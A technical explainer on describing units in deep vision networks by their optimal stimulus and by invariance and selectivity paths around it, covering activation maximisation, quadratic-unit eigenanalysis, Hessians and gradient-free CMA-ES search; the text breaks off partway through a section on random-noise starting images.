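# Characterising units in deep vision networks by their best stimulus and the paths of invariance and selectivity around it

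## What a unit's best stimulus shows and what it leaves out

A deep vision network is a program that passes an image through a series of layers, the last of which gives an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. Each layer consists of many units, or artificial neurons. A unit computes a single number, its response, from all or part of the image. In most networks, training determines what each unit responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a given unit does.

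Neuroscientists commonly describe a cell in the visual cortex by the stimulus that it responds to most strongly, and a unit in a deep vision network can be described the same way. But a single image doesn't show how the response changes when the image changes. A fuller description adds the changes that leave the response high (invariance) and the changes that lower it fastest (selectivity). Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, proposed a way to search for the best image and both kinds of change using only the unit's responses. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also look for invariances with a search of this kind.

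### What a unit computes

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) describes in detail the parts of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that classifies images. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each made up of three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue, that are 11 pixels wide and 11 high. A unit multiplies every pixel under its filter by the weight at that position, adds up the products and subtracts a constant. The sum is large when the bright and dark parts of the image line up with the positive and negative weights. AlexNet repeats this sum with the same filter at every fourth pixel across the image. This operation, called convolution, gives a 55 × 55 grid of results per filter.

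Rectification comes next: negative results become zero. Up to this point the unit is the function

f(x) = max(0, ⟨k, x⟩ − b),

where x is the image patch written as a list of pixel values, k is the filter, ⟨k, x⟩ is the sum of products and b is the constant. Pooling then takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 block of neighbouring results. If an edge in the image moves slightly, the largest value may turn up elsewhere in the block, but the maximum hardly changes. After a normalisation step, which scales each result by the activity of a few other filters, the second layer runs its own filters over the outputs of the first, and so on.

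The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its response. In AlexNet, it grows from 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer to 163 in the fifth, for an image 227 pixels wide. Units in the last three layers take input from the whole image. Because convolution applies the same filter across the image, AlexNet has 22,096 distinct units among its total of about 1.5 million.

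A first-layer unit's filter shows what the unit responds to. Deeper units have no such filter, because rectification and pooling come between their weights and the pixels.

### The landscape, and why energy stays fixed

A grey patch of 11 × 11 pixels is a list of 121 numbers, and so a point in a space of 121 dimensions. The unit's response is then a height above each point, and the whole surface is its tuning landscape. The optimal stimulus is the highest point that a search can find. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set this up as a problem of optimisation under the name activation maximisation, and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with introducing it. They look for

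x̂ = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a fixed number.

The condition on length is the fixed-energy constraint, and without it the problem often has no sensible answer. For a linear unit, f(x) = ⟨k, x⟩, with pixel values measured as departures from mid-grey, doubling every departure keeps the pattern the same but doubles its contrast and the unit's response, so there is no best image. With the length fixed, the only best image is the filter k scaled to that length. Tsai and Cox use the constraint because contrast modulates the responses of many neurons, but this effect is of little interest to someone who wants to know which pattern a neuron is tuned to.

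The choice of constraint affects the result. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) point out in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* that a striped pattern of fixed contrast can spread over any area at full strength, while one of fixed energy grows fainter as it spreads. The level of energy also matters. If a unit's response is the sum of a linear part and a squared part, the linear part determines the best image at very low energy and the squared part determines it at very high energy. Researchers usually choose a typical value. Erhan and colleagues, for example, rescale the image after every step of the search to the average length of the images in the dataset.

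Images of equal energy all lie at the same distance from the origin, that is, on a sphere. With the length set to 1 for convenience, the natural measure of how far an image x has moved from the optimal stimulus x̂ is the angle δ between them, given by cos(δ) = ⟨x, x̂⟩. For any angle other than 0 and π, every image on the sphere has exactly one description of the form

x(δ) = cos(δ)·x̂ + sin(δ)·w,

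where w is an image of length 1 that is orthogonal to x̂, meaning ⟨w, x̂⟩ = 0. The length comes out right because cos²(δ) + sin²(δ) = 1. If w stays the same while δ grows, the image travels along a great circle, as a ship does that leaves the north pole along a meridian. In terms of pixels, x̂ fades out while w fades in. At δ = 0.1π (18°) the mixture is 0.95 of x̂ and 0.31 of w; at 0.5π nothing of x̂ remains. Choosing w means choosing a direction of change, and for a patch of 121 pixels there are 120 independent ones.

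Tsai and Cox stop at 0.5π, on the grounds that images farther out are only the negatives of nearer ones. (A unit can respond quite differently to an image and to its negative, so this is a judgement about which images are interesting rather than a symmetry of the unit.)

### Two units with the same best patch

A Gabor patch is a pattern of parallel stripes multiplied by a Gaussian, so that it fades out towards its edges. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond well to Gabor patches, and the early filters of trained networks often resemble them. The position of the stripes within the patch is its phase. Let g₀ be a Gabor patch and g₉₀ the same patch with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. These two images are orthogonal to a good approximation, although they look nearly the same to a person. Shifting the stripes by an angle φ therefore moves the image along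 a great circle, with x̂ = g₀, w = g₉₀ and δ = φ.

The simple unit computes max(0, ⟨g₀, x⟩). The complex unit computes ⟨g₀, x⟩² + ⟨g₉₀, x⟩², the standard "energy model" of a complex cell in neuroscience. For both, g₀ is a best image with response 1. As the stripes slide, the simple unit's response falls as cos(φ), to 0.71 at 45° and to zero at 90°. The complex unit's response is cos²(φ) + sin²(φ), which is 1 at every phase, but this phase invariance is not visible in a picture of g₀.

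If a complex unit is a perfect energy model, a whole ring of images excites it equally, so repeated searches from different starting points can land at different phases and reveal the invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, agree that this can work in the perfect case, but think a real unit is more likely to be imperfect. They consider Hubel and Wiesel's older model of the complex cell, which pools several simple cells with different preferred phases. If the weights vary a little, the response rises and falls as the stripes slide, but stays above 80% of its maximum. One phase is still slightly better than the rest, so a search for the maximum tends to end there, as four out of six did in their simulation. Such a search returns a single Gabor patch, just as it does for the simple unit.

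In early work on activation maximisation, Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches from random starting images for each unit they tested, in three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images. Most of the searches for a third-layer unit ended at roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that the response has a single peak, and concluded that showing the peak characterises the unit well. The responses in those networks may well have a single peak, but it doesn't follow that the peak characterises the unit well, because a response shaped like a long, almost level ridge with one slightly higher spot also has a single peak.

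The problem also occurs outside textbook models. Berkes and Wiskott trained units on sequences of moving natural images, and one unit kept 99.6% of its peak response when the stripes of its best patch were shifted by 90°. They call a description by the optimal stimulus "at least incomplete", partly because the best image may also lie in a region of the input space that ordinary images rarely reach. Quite different images would then account for most of the unit's activity.

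### Tests with stimuli chosen in advance

The obvious way to test a unit's invariance is to transform its input and see whether it still responds. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) turned this test into a score in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. For each unit, they set a threshold that its response exceeds for about 1% of random inputs, and counted the unit as firing when its response was above that threshold. They then transformed inputs that drive the unit close to its maximum, and divided the share of transformed inputs that still made it fire by the 1% rate. A score of 95 means that the unit kept firing for about 95% of the transformed images. Without the division, a unit that fires for every input would look perfectly invariant.

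Their transformations came from two sources. One was artificial gratings, which they shifted or rotated. The other was video of natural scenes at sixty frames a second, in which a patch up to five frames earlier or later counted as a transformed version of the original. In stacked autoencoders (networks in which each layer learns to reconstruct the output of the one below) invariance rose only modestly with depth, and less than it did with the right training settings. A two-layer convolutional deep belief network, which learns without labels and has pooling built in, showed larger gains:

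| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grating, shifted stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 | +38% |
| Grating, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 | +49% |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 | +51% |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 | +80% |

Part of the gain comes from the design, since pooling is meant to absorb small shifts. Second-layer units also had receptive fields 31 pixels across, compared with 11 in the first layer, so the same shift covers a smaller share of the field. The trend has not held up well as a general rule. Pospisil and colleagues report that two studies from 2016 applied the same score to networks like AlexNet, and that one found a weak and uneven rise with depth while the other found no trend.

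Pospisil and colleagues took their stimuli from earlier experiments on V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual cortex. The set had 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 images in all, and they showed it to AlexNet's 22,096 distinct units. To each unit's responses they fitted a model with two preferences, one for how sharply a shape's outline curves and one for where around the shape the curve sits. The model fitted many units about as well as it fits good V4 neurons. In a copy of the network with random weights, only 14% of units had a correlation with the model above 0.5, and none reached the top of the range found in the trained network, so the good fits depend heavily on training.

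They also moved the shapes and measured whether a unit's ranking of them stayed the same, which Goodfellow's score does not measure. For one unit in the second convolutional layer, shapes 13 pixels left of centre still produced 87% of the maximum overall response, but the shape-by-shape correlation between its responses there and at the centre was close to zero. The unit was about as active as before, but for different shapes. This kind of translation invariance increased clearly with depth, and only the four deepest layers had typical values near or above those of V4.

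The shape set consists of white silhouettes on black, which contain only some of what the deep units are mostly tuned to. Pospisil and colleagues compared the shapes with 50,000 photographs, using the ten units in each layer that best combined curvature tuning with translation invariance. In convolutional layers two to four, the best photograph drove these units about twice as strongly as the best shape did. The ratio rose to between four and five in the first two fully connected layers and to more than eight in the output layer. Across the whole network, 13% of units did not respond to any of the shapes.

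Tests of this kind give results that are easy to describe ("tolerates shifts", "tuned to sharp corners at the upper left"), and researchers can show the same images to a network and a monkey. But they cannot reveal a transformation nobody thought to try. Someone who rotated and rescaled the complex unit's Gabor patch, but never slid its stripes, would mistake it for a narrowly tuned unit. Cadena and colleagues make this objection to Goodfellow's tests, and Tsai and Cox warn more broadly that stimuli built from a few parameters can strongly bias the results.

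### Two paths away from the peak

Tsai and Cox replace the list of transformations with a search. Fix an angle δ, and consider all images of the fixed energy at exactly that angle from the optimal stimulus. Find the one with the highest response and the one with the lowest. Then do the same at a larger angle (they use 0.1π, 0.2π and so on up to 0.5π). The images with the highest responses, in order, make up the invariance path. Those with the lowest make up the selectivity path. In symbols,

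x⁺(δ) = arg max f(x) and x⁻(δ) = arg min f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and ⟨x, x̂⟩ = cos(δ).

The invariance and selectivity paths distinguish the two units that shared a best patch. For the simple unit, every image at angle δ from that patch gives the response cos(δ), so searching for the highest or the lowest response gives the same curve, which later serves as a baseline. For the complex unit, the invariance path slides the stripes, and the response stays at 1 throughout. The search finds this sliding without it being specified in advance. Along the selectivity path, the response falls as cos²(δ), to one half at 45° and zero at 90°. This path is less informative because any direction orthogonal to both Gabor patches lowers the response equally fast, including random noise with those two components removed.

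Both paths are necessary because a unit with the same response to every image has a perfectly flat invariance path. Only the selectivity path, found by searching for low responses, shows that such a unit is unselective. Goodfellow and colleagues divide by the firing rate on random inputs for the same reason.

The paths need not follow great circles. A separate search at each angle δ lets the direction w change as δ grows, so a path can bend on the sphere, whereas Berkes and Wiskott pick a direction at the peak and keep to it. However, the response landscape of a deep unit can have many local peaks and dips, and Tsai and Cox say that no optimisation method can guarantee finding its true maximum. A path therefore consists of the highest or lowest responses found, and a better search could still raise the invariance path or lower the selectivity path.

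## Quadratic units, where the answer can be computed exactly

For one family of nonlinear units, algebra can replace the search. A quadratic unit computes

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c,

where x is the image as a list of N pixel values, g(x) is the response, and f is now a filter. The term fᵀx is the usual sum of pixels times weights. The term xᵀHx works on pairs of pixels: H is an N × N table of weights, and the unit multiplies the two pixel values in each pair, multiplies the product by the pair's weight, and adds up the results. H is symmetric, since pixel 3 times pixel 7 equals pixel 7 times pixel 3. The constant c shifts every response by the same amount. The energy model of a complex cell is a quadratic unit with f = 0, because squaring a weighted sum of pixels gives a sum over pairs.

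Berkes and Wiskott developed their methods for quadratic units that they had trained as a model of V1. They shifted, rotated and zoomed a 16 × 16 window across natural images, and reduced each patch from 256 pixel values to the 50 combinations of pixels that vary most. They then used slow feature analysis to find the quadratic units whose responses change as slowly as possible over the resulting sequences of patches. Each unit's response had to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out constant responses, and different units had to be uncorrelated. Most of the resulting units resemble complex cells. They respond to edges and tolerate phase shifts, and stripes at other orientations inhibit some of them.

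### The patterns inside H

An eigenvector of H is an image v that H only rescales, so that Hv = μv. The number μ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric H has N eigenvectors that are orthogonal to each other, here v₁, v₂ and so on, in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If each has length 1, the unit can be rewritten as

g(x) = ½μ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + ½μ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + … + fᵀx + c.

Each eigenvector therefore acts as a filter, and the unit squares the filter's output and weights it by the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues excite the unit, and those with negative eigenvalues inhibit it.

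The five largest eigenvalues of Berkes and Wiskott's unit 4 are 6.56, 6.54, 4.72, 4.64 and 3.81, and the five smallest are −2.89, −3.69, −3.74, −4.96 and −5.00. The first two eigenvectors are Gabor patches that differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle, like g₀ and g₉₀ in the complex unit. The last two are Gabor patches whose stripes run at right angles to those of the first two, so stripes in that direction suppress the response.

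The rewritten formula is also a small two-layer network, but other such networks compute the same g. Once the excitatory filters are scaled by their weights, they can be rotated among themselves without changing any response, and so can the inhibitory ones. When Berkes and Wiskott rotated unit 4's filters at random in this way, the filters lost much of their structure, although their orientation and stripe width were still recognisable. How the filters look therefore depends partly on which version of the network a researcher has, while the optimal stimulus and the responses around it depend only on g.

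### Solving for the optimal stimulus

The gradient of g at an image is the list of rates at which the response changes with each pixel, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. For a quadratic unit it is Hx + f. At the best image on the sphere ‖x‖ = ρ, the gradient must point straight out of the sphere or straight in. If it had any component along the surface, moving that way would raise the response. So for some number λ,

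Hx + f = λx, and therefore x = (λI − H)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every image unchanged. Only λ is still unknown. Written out in eigenvectors, the solution is

x = Σ vᵢ (vᵢᵀf) / (λ − μᵢ).

This multiplies each component of the filter f by 1/(λ − μᵢ), so the components along the most exciting patterns get the largest factors. Berkes and Wiskott cite a theorem from optimisation that λ can't be smaller than μ₁ at the maximum. Above μ₁, every denominator grows with λ, so the image gets steadily shorter and only one λ gives it length ρ. That value is at most μ₁ + ‖f‖/ρ. A computer can find it by bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint of the interval, checking whether the image is too long or too short, and keeping the half that contains the answer.

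For a two-pixel unit with g(x) = x₁² + 0.6x₁ + 2.4x₂ and ρ = 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and f is (0.6, 2.4), so λ lies between 2 and 4.47. The midpoint, 3.24, gives an image of length 0.89, which is too short. The next try, 2.62, gives 1.33, which is too long. The search converges to λ = 3, where x = (0.6/1, 2.4/3) = (0.6, 0.8). The response there is 2.64, compared with 2.53 for the filter scaled to length 1 and 1.6 for the first eigenvector. The best image points in a direction between those two. If the allowed length ρ is 10, the best image becomes (9.93, 1.16), close to the direction of the first eigenvector.

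If f = 0, the formula for x does not apply, and the optimal stimulus is v₁ scaled to length ρ. Most of Berkes and Wiskott's units are close to this case. For 48 of the first 50, the quadratic term contributes more to the response at the optimal stimulus than the filter or the constant. The optimal stimulus looks like a Gabor patch for almost all the units. Berkes and Wiskott also maximise −g in the same way to find the image that lowers the response most, which usually resembles a Gabor patch too.

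### Why a peak has no exact invariances

In general, no change to the optimal stimulus leaves the response exactly the same, because it falls in every direction from a strict maximum, however slowly.

At an ordinary image, by contrast, only the component of a movement along the gradient on the sphere changes the response to first order. An image on a sphere in N dimensions can move in N − 1 independent directions, so N − 2 directions leave the response unchanged to first order. Berkes and Wiskott point out that the response can also stay exactly constant, because by the implicit function theorem a surface of N − 2 dimensions passes through the image on which the response does not change. With three pixels, the sphere is an ordinary globe and this surface is a contour line. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the surface has 254 dimensions. Such a surface is part of a level set, which later studies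 measure directly in networks.

The paper calls the result "somewhat surprising", and it affects how to read claims about invariance. A unit has no exact invariance at its peak, but at an ordinary point a vast number of changes leave its response constant. If a researcher finds that the response to an image at such a point stays constant as the image rotates, rotation is only one of those changes. It stands out because people recognise it, while most of the others have no name. The unit may be no more tolerant of rotation than of the rest, so finding an exact invariance away from the peak is not informative.

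The exception is a peak that isn't strict. If f = 0 and the two largest eigenvalues are equal, the response is the same all along the circle through v₁ and v₂. This is the perfect energy model, which responds equally to all phases. In unit 4 the eigenvalues are 6.56 and 6.54, so the response has a peak on the circle and, strictly speaking, the unit has no phase invariance. A definition that excludes such a unit is not much use, so Berkes and Wiskott relax it and look for the directions in which the response falls most slowly.

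### The flattest directions

To compare directions, they move away from the optimal stimulus along great circles, the straightest paths that stay on the sphere. Take the fixed length as the unit of length, which rescales H and f but doesn't change the images. An image at angle δ in direction w is then x(δ) = cos(δ)·x̂ + sin(δ)·w, as before, and its response is

g(x(δ)) = ½cos²(δ)·x̂ᵀHx̂ + sin(δ)cos(δ)·x̂ᵀHw + ½sin²(δ)·wᵀHw + cos(δ)·fᵀx̂ + sin(δ)·fᵀw + c.

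At δ = 0 the slope is (Hx̂ + f)ᵀw. Since Hx̂ + f = λx̂ and w is orthogonal to x̂, this is zero, as it should be at a peak. Differentiating twice and setting δ = 0 gives

wᵀHw − x̂ᵀHx̂ − fᵀx̂ = wᵀHw − λ.

This second derivative measures how sharply the response bends downward. Its only term that depends on the direction is wᵀHw, so the response is flattest along the unit vector w orthogonal to x̂ that maximises wᵀHw.

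The optimal stimulus x̂ need not be an eigenvector of H, so the search for w must be restricted to directions orthogonal to x̂. Berkes and Wiskott construct N − 1 images of length 1 that are orthogonal to x̂ and to each other, and use them as the columns of a matrix B. These images span the tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move from x̂ while staying on the sphere. The matrix H̃ = BᵀHB is H restricted to that space. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, multiplied by B to turn it back into an image, is the flattest direction. The other eigenvectors, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, give increasingly steep directions, and the last gives the steepest of all.

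If f = 0, then x̂ = v₁ and λ = μ₁. The directions, from flattest to steepest, are then v₂, v₃ and so on, with second derivatives μᵢ − μ₁. The same direction stays best at every angle because the response depends on w only through wᵀHw. Tsai and Cox's invariance path is therefore the great circle towards v₂, and their selectivity path is the great circle towards the last eigenvector.

With a filter term, the paths can bend. Using Hx̂ + f = λx̂ once more, the part of the response that depends on w comes to

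½sin²(δ)·wᵀHw + sin(δ)(1 − cos(δ))·fᵀw.

Close to the peak, 1 − cos(δ) is tiny, so the first part determines which direction has the highest response. Farther out, the second part matters more, and that direction turns towards f. Berkes and Wiskott say their definition of invariance applies only in a small neighbourhood of the optimal stimulus, and that they follow great circles beyond it only to visualise the result.

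### Unit 4, worked through

The filter term of unit 4 is small. Without it and the constant, the response at angle δ towards the i-th eigenvector, relative to the peak, is

(μ₁cos²(δ) + μᵢsin²(δ)) / μ₁.

With the published eigenvalues, this gives:

| Eigenvalue of the direction | Response at 45° | Response at 90° | Angle at which 80% is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.54 | 99.8% | 99.7% | never reached |
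| 4.72 | 86% | 72% | 58° |
| 4.64 | 85% | 71% | 56° |
| 3.81 | 79% | 58% | 44° |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 27° |
| −5.00 | 12% | −76% | 20° |

Berkes and Wiskott computed the same kind of walk with all the terms included, and stopped when the response dropped below 80% or the angle reached 90°. At 90°, the response was 99.6% towards the phase-shifted Gabor patch and 99.5% in the opposite direction. This difference can only come from the filter, because the squared terms are the same for w and −w. In a second walk, which rotated the stripes, the response fell below 80% at 55°. Berkes and Wiskott don't say which eigenvalue this walk belongs to, but 4.64 fits slightly better than 4.72.

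A pattern with an eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing to the quadratic term. Since training used only 50 dimensions, 206 of the 256 eigenvalues are zero. Moving 45° towards one of these patterns halves the unit's response, only because the optimal stimulus is fading out. Moving towards the last eigenvector, the Gabor patch at right angles, reduces the response much more because that pattern also inhibits the unit.

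The steepest direction is even more informative for another of their units, number 28. The unit's largest eigenvalue is 12.23 and its smallest is −12.03. The corresponding patterns are both vertical edges, but the one in the bottom half of the receptive field excites the unit, while the one in the top half inhibits it. By the same formula, an equal mixture of the two patterns keeps less than 1% of the peak response. Physiologists call such a unit end-inhibited, because it responds to a short edge but stops responding when the edge gets longer. A picture of its optimal stimulus would not reveal this, because it shows only the short edge.

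### From eigenvectors to recognisable changes

Berkes and Wiskott also published animations of six of the invariances they found: changes in phase, position, size, stripe frequency, orientation and curvature. In their printed examples of the last five, the images are 29° to 59° from the optimal stimulus and produce 80% to 92% of the response it does. A person still had to name each invariance by looking at the result.

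It can be hard to tell what a direction does from its eigenvector alone. The eigenvector behind the curvature change looks almost unstructured, but adding it to the optimal stimulus bends the stripes. Berkes and Wiskott use this example to criticise two studies from 2003 that displayed the eigenvectors of quadratic units as "relevant features" and discarded some for lacking structure. In one of these studies, Hashimoto found a unit whose first two eigenvectors were matching Gabor patches and whose third had a slightly different orientation. Hashimoto thought the third made the unit hard to interpret, but Berkes and Wiskott suggest that it may represent tolerance to rotation, as expected of a complex cell.

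### Comparison with random quadratic units

Every unit's response peak has a flattest direction, even if the unit's weights are arbitrary. Berkes and Wiskott therefore compared their units with random quadratic units to find out which invariances were flatter than chance would produce.

To make the comparison fair, Berkes and Wiskott required the random units to have the same mean and variance as the trained units. If the random units' responses varied much more over natural images, their landscapes would be steeper for that reason alone. A quadratic unit is a weighted sum of the pixels and of all products of two pixels, which can be treated as one longer list of inputs. Berkes and Wiskott rescaled this list so that weight vectors of the same length give responses with the same variance over the training data, and then drew weight vectors of length 1 at random. Each of these gives a quadratic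 unit with mean zero and variance one.

They picked one second derivative at random from each of 50,000 random units, so that the values were independent. They counted an invariance of a trained unit as significant if its second derivative was closer to zero than the 95% limit of this distribution. Among the first 50 trained units, 28% of all invariances were significant. The flattest direction, the phase shift, was significant in every unit. Forty-six of the 50 units had three or more significant invariances, and the slowest units had the most.

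The figure of 28% is stronger evidence than the count of 46. Each unit has 49 invariances, one for each remaining dimension. If the limit leaves 5% of the random values on the flat side, a random unit would have between two and three "significant" invariances on average, so three is hardly more than chance. The trained units average almost 14. Berkes and Wiskott caution that the eigenvalues of one unit depend on each other, so the test applies to single invariances, not to combinations of them.

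### When the optimal stimulus is atypical

An exactly computed optimal stimulus can still mislead if the unit hardly ever receives anything like it. Berkes and Wiskott note that this problem can be recognised when the response to the optimal stimulus lies far outside the unit's normal range of activity. They mention a similar effect in recordings from neurons, which can respond differently to artificial gratings than to natural scenes. They still find optimal stimuli "extremely informative in practice".

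Erhan and colleagues compared optimal stimuli with more typical inputs in deep belief networks, which can generate inputs as well as respond to them. They fixed one unit at its highest value and let the network generate images consistent with that value. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the average of these images looked like a digit or two superimposed digits. Maximising the same units' responses mostly produced parts of digits. They thought the parts might represent a single unit more accurately, since many other units help shape a generated digit. However, a generated digit is much closer to the inputs the unit receives in use. Later methods tried to combine these two advantages in one image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), for example, restrict activation maximisation to natural-looking images.

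### Gradient ascent when there is no formula

A deep unit has no H or f to solve for, but its gradient is easy to compute, because the chain rule carries it back through the layers to the pixels. Erhan and colleagues use it to climb. They start from an image of random pixels, compute the gradient of the response, and take a small step in that direction:

x ← x + ε∇g(x), then x ← ρx/‖x‖.

The second operation puts the image back on the sphere. They repeat both operations until the response hardly rises. One step size ε worked for all units in a layer. They did not restrict pixels to the valid image range, because doing so made the results worse for digits.

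When such a climb is run on a quadratic unit with f = 0, each step multiplies the image's component along vᵢ by 1 + εμᵢ. Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between components, so the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. For unit 4 with ε = 0.1, the factors for the first two eigenvectors are 1.656 and 1.654. The ratio of the first component to the second therefore takes about 570 steps to double, while its ratio to the third takes only about six. After a few dozen steps, the image is a good Gabor patch whose phase still depends on the starting point. The response then rises so slowly that a program could easily stop there. Runs from several starting points could then end at different phases and reveal the invariance, but only because the program stopped early.

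Erhan and colleagues reported that most of their starts agreed for digits and for patches of 12 × 12 pixels. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single best pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those were simple. Disagreement between starts also isn't a dependable way to find invariances in larger networks. Cadena and colleagues found strong invariances in fairly early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, that repeated random starts had missed.

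### The Hessian of a network unit

Once gradient ascent has found a peak, the curvature around it can be measured numerically. Le, Ngiam and colleagues did this in *Tiled convolutional neural networks* (2010) for a network designed to learn its own invariances. In an ordinary convolutional network, pooling combines copies of one filter at neighbouring positions, so it mainly provides tolerance to shifts. In a tiled network, neighbouring units can have different filters, and only units a set number of steps apart share weights. A pooling unit can then combine, for example, filters at slightly different orientations. It squares their outputs, adds the squares and takes the square root.

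The method follows Berkes and Wiskott, except that H is now the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the response at the optimal stimulus. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* includes a proof that this works for any smooth unit. Along a great circle, the second derivative at the peak is

wᵀHw − ∇g(x̂)ᵀx̂.

The second term is the same for every direction, so the flattest and steepest directions are again eigenvectors of H restricted to the tangent space. Each path then follows the great circle in one of these directions until the response drops below 70% of its maximum.

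The examples in Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* come from a network with one tiled layer, trained on small greyscale photographs. One unit has a Gabor patch as its optimal stimulus, and its five flattest directions shift, rotate or rescale the stripes. In its steepest direction, the two edges of the patch rotate in opposite directions, which suggests that the unit is sensitive to whether the edges are parallel. Units with random weights can also have grating-like optimal stimuli, but their flattest directions are often messy and produce no recognisable change. This is good evidence that the directions contain information the optimal stimulus lacks, although it comes from visual inspection of example units and not from a count.

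These examples are a fairly easy test of the method, though. The sum under the square root is a quadratic unit with f = 0, and taking a square root never changes which of two images gives the higher response. The optimal stimulus and the order of the directions are therefore the same as for the quadratic unit, and Berkes and Wiskott's formulas would have given them. The numerical Hessian is needed for networks with several layers, where it has two weaknesses besides being local.

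The Hessian is hard to use in deep networks because it can be very large and because it can be zero. For a patch of 10 × 10 pixels it has 10,000 entries, but for AlexNet's colour images, which are 227 pixels wide, it would have about 24 billion. It can be zero because a network made only of weighted sums, rectification and max pooling is piecewise linear, which means that the space of images divides into regions and the response is a linear function within each one. All second derivatives are zero inside a region, so the formula gives the same curvature in every direction and can't rank the directions. The invariances of such a unit come from the boundaries between regions, where second derivatives don't exist. Estimating second derivatives from small finite steps can pick up some of these boundaries, but the result then depends on the step size.

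In a 2010 technical report, Dumitru Erhan, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio used a search that isn't local to the peak. In *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan describes new tools for visualising the "invariance manifold" of units in upper layers, and says the results are interpretable and allow comparison of ways to pre-train a network. Tsai and Cox's invariance path is also non-local, since they run a separate search at each distance.

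## Searching for the best stimulus and the two paths without gradients

The formulas for quadratic units need the table H, and gradient ascent needs the network's weights. An experimenter recording from a neuron in a living brain has neither and can only show images and measure the responses. Tsai and Cox wanted a method that could also work in this case, so they treat the network as a black box. Their program only sends in images and reads the responses, even though most artificial networks have gradients.

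Searching without gradients takes more computation. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the unit's response changes with each of the 441 pixels in a 21 × 21 patch, using as much computation as a few evaluations of the unit. Without it, a program would have to change one pixel at a time and evaluate the unit 441 more times to estimate the same rates.

Tsai and Cox constrain the images only by fixing their energy at the average for the face photographs in their recognition task. Every pixel can otherwise vary independently.

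### Climbing with CMA-ES

Their search algorithm, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidate images from a Gaussian distribution and reshapes that distribution according to which candidates did well. The Gaussian has a mean m, the current best guess; a step size σ; and a covariance matrix C, an N × N table that determines the shape of the cloud of candidates around m. C starts as the identity matrix, which makes the cloud round.

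Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes how one generation of the algorithm works. Leaving out some refinements, it goes as follows:

1. Draw K candidates xₖ = m + σyₖ, where each yₖ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Measure the response to each candidate and rank the candidates from best to worst.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best half, with the largest weight on the best candidate.
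4. Replace C by (1 − c)C + c·Σ aᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, where the sum runs over the best half, aᵢ is the weight of candidate i, and c is a small learning rate.
5. Lengthen or shorten the step size σ.

The fourth step stretches the cloud along the directions of the latest successful steps. In a two-dimensional example from Hansen, the cloud starts as a circle with a standard deviation of 1, the successful step has a length of 2.28, and c is 0.17. After the update, the standard deviation is 1.31 along the step and 0.91 across it, so similar steps are more likely in the next generation.

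For the fifth step, the algorithm keeps a running sum of the recent moves of m. If the moves point in similar directions, the sum is longer than random moves would produce, and the algorithm increases σ because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance. If the moves cancel out, it decreases σ. It also uses the sum to update C.

For a patch of N pixels, Hansen's default population is 4 + ⌊3 ln N⌋ candidates, which is 18 for 121 pixels and 22 for 441. With 18 candidates, the best one gets 30% of the weight in the new mean, the next gets 21%, and the ninth gets less than 1%.

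These calculations use only the order of the responses, so squaring all the responses of a unit that never responds negatively would not change the search. But the algorithm cannot rank the candidates when the unit responds equally to all of them, which can happen when rectification sets the unit's response to zero over a whole region of images.

On a quadratic landscape with a single peak, the best shape for the CMA-ES cloud is, up to scale, the inverse of the Hessian (the table of curvatures), so the cloud should be longest in the direction in which the response falls most slowly. Hansen says that intuition and experiments strongly support this, but that a rigorous proof is missing. In principle, then, a search for the optimal stimulus also learns the flattest directions around it.

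In practice, learning the whole Hessian takes too long. By Hansen's rule of thumb, C needs about 2,700 generations to replace 63% of its information for 121 pixels, and about 30,000 for 441. Tsai and Cox's budget for the optimal stimulus allows only about 670 and 2,000 generations, respectively, at the default population sizes. If the landscape has one direction much flatter than the others, the running sum lets the algorithm learn it far sooner, in a number of evaluations proportional to N. The search can therefore pick up a few prominent directions. Tsai and Cox report that it usually finds the most salient pattern quickly.

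### From noise to an optimal stimulus

Tsai and Cox generate 1,000 random patterns, measure the response to each, and start the search from the best one. The patterns are 1/f-type noise. A parameter α determines how quickly the strength of the pattern falls off from coarse to fine detail: α = 0 gives white noise, in which every pixel is independent, and a value of 4 gives smooth blobs. (They write the noise as 1/f^α and list α from −4 to 0. Taken literally, this would strengthen the fine detail, so the minus sign is probably a slip.)

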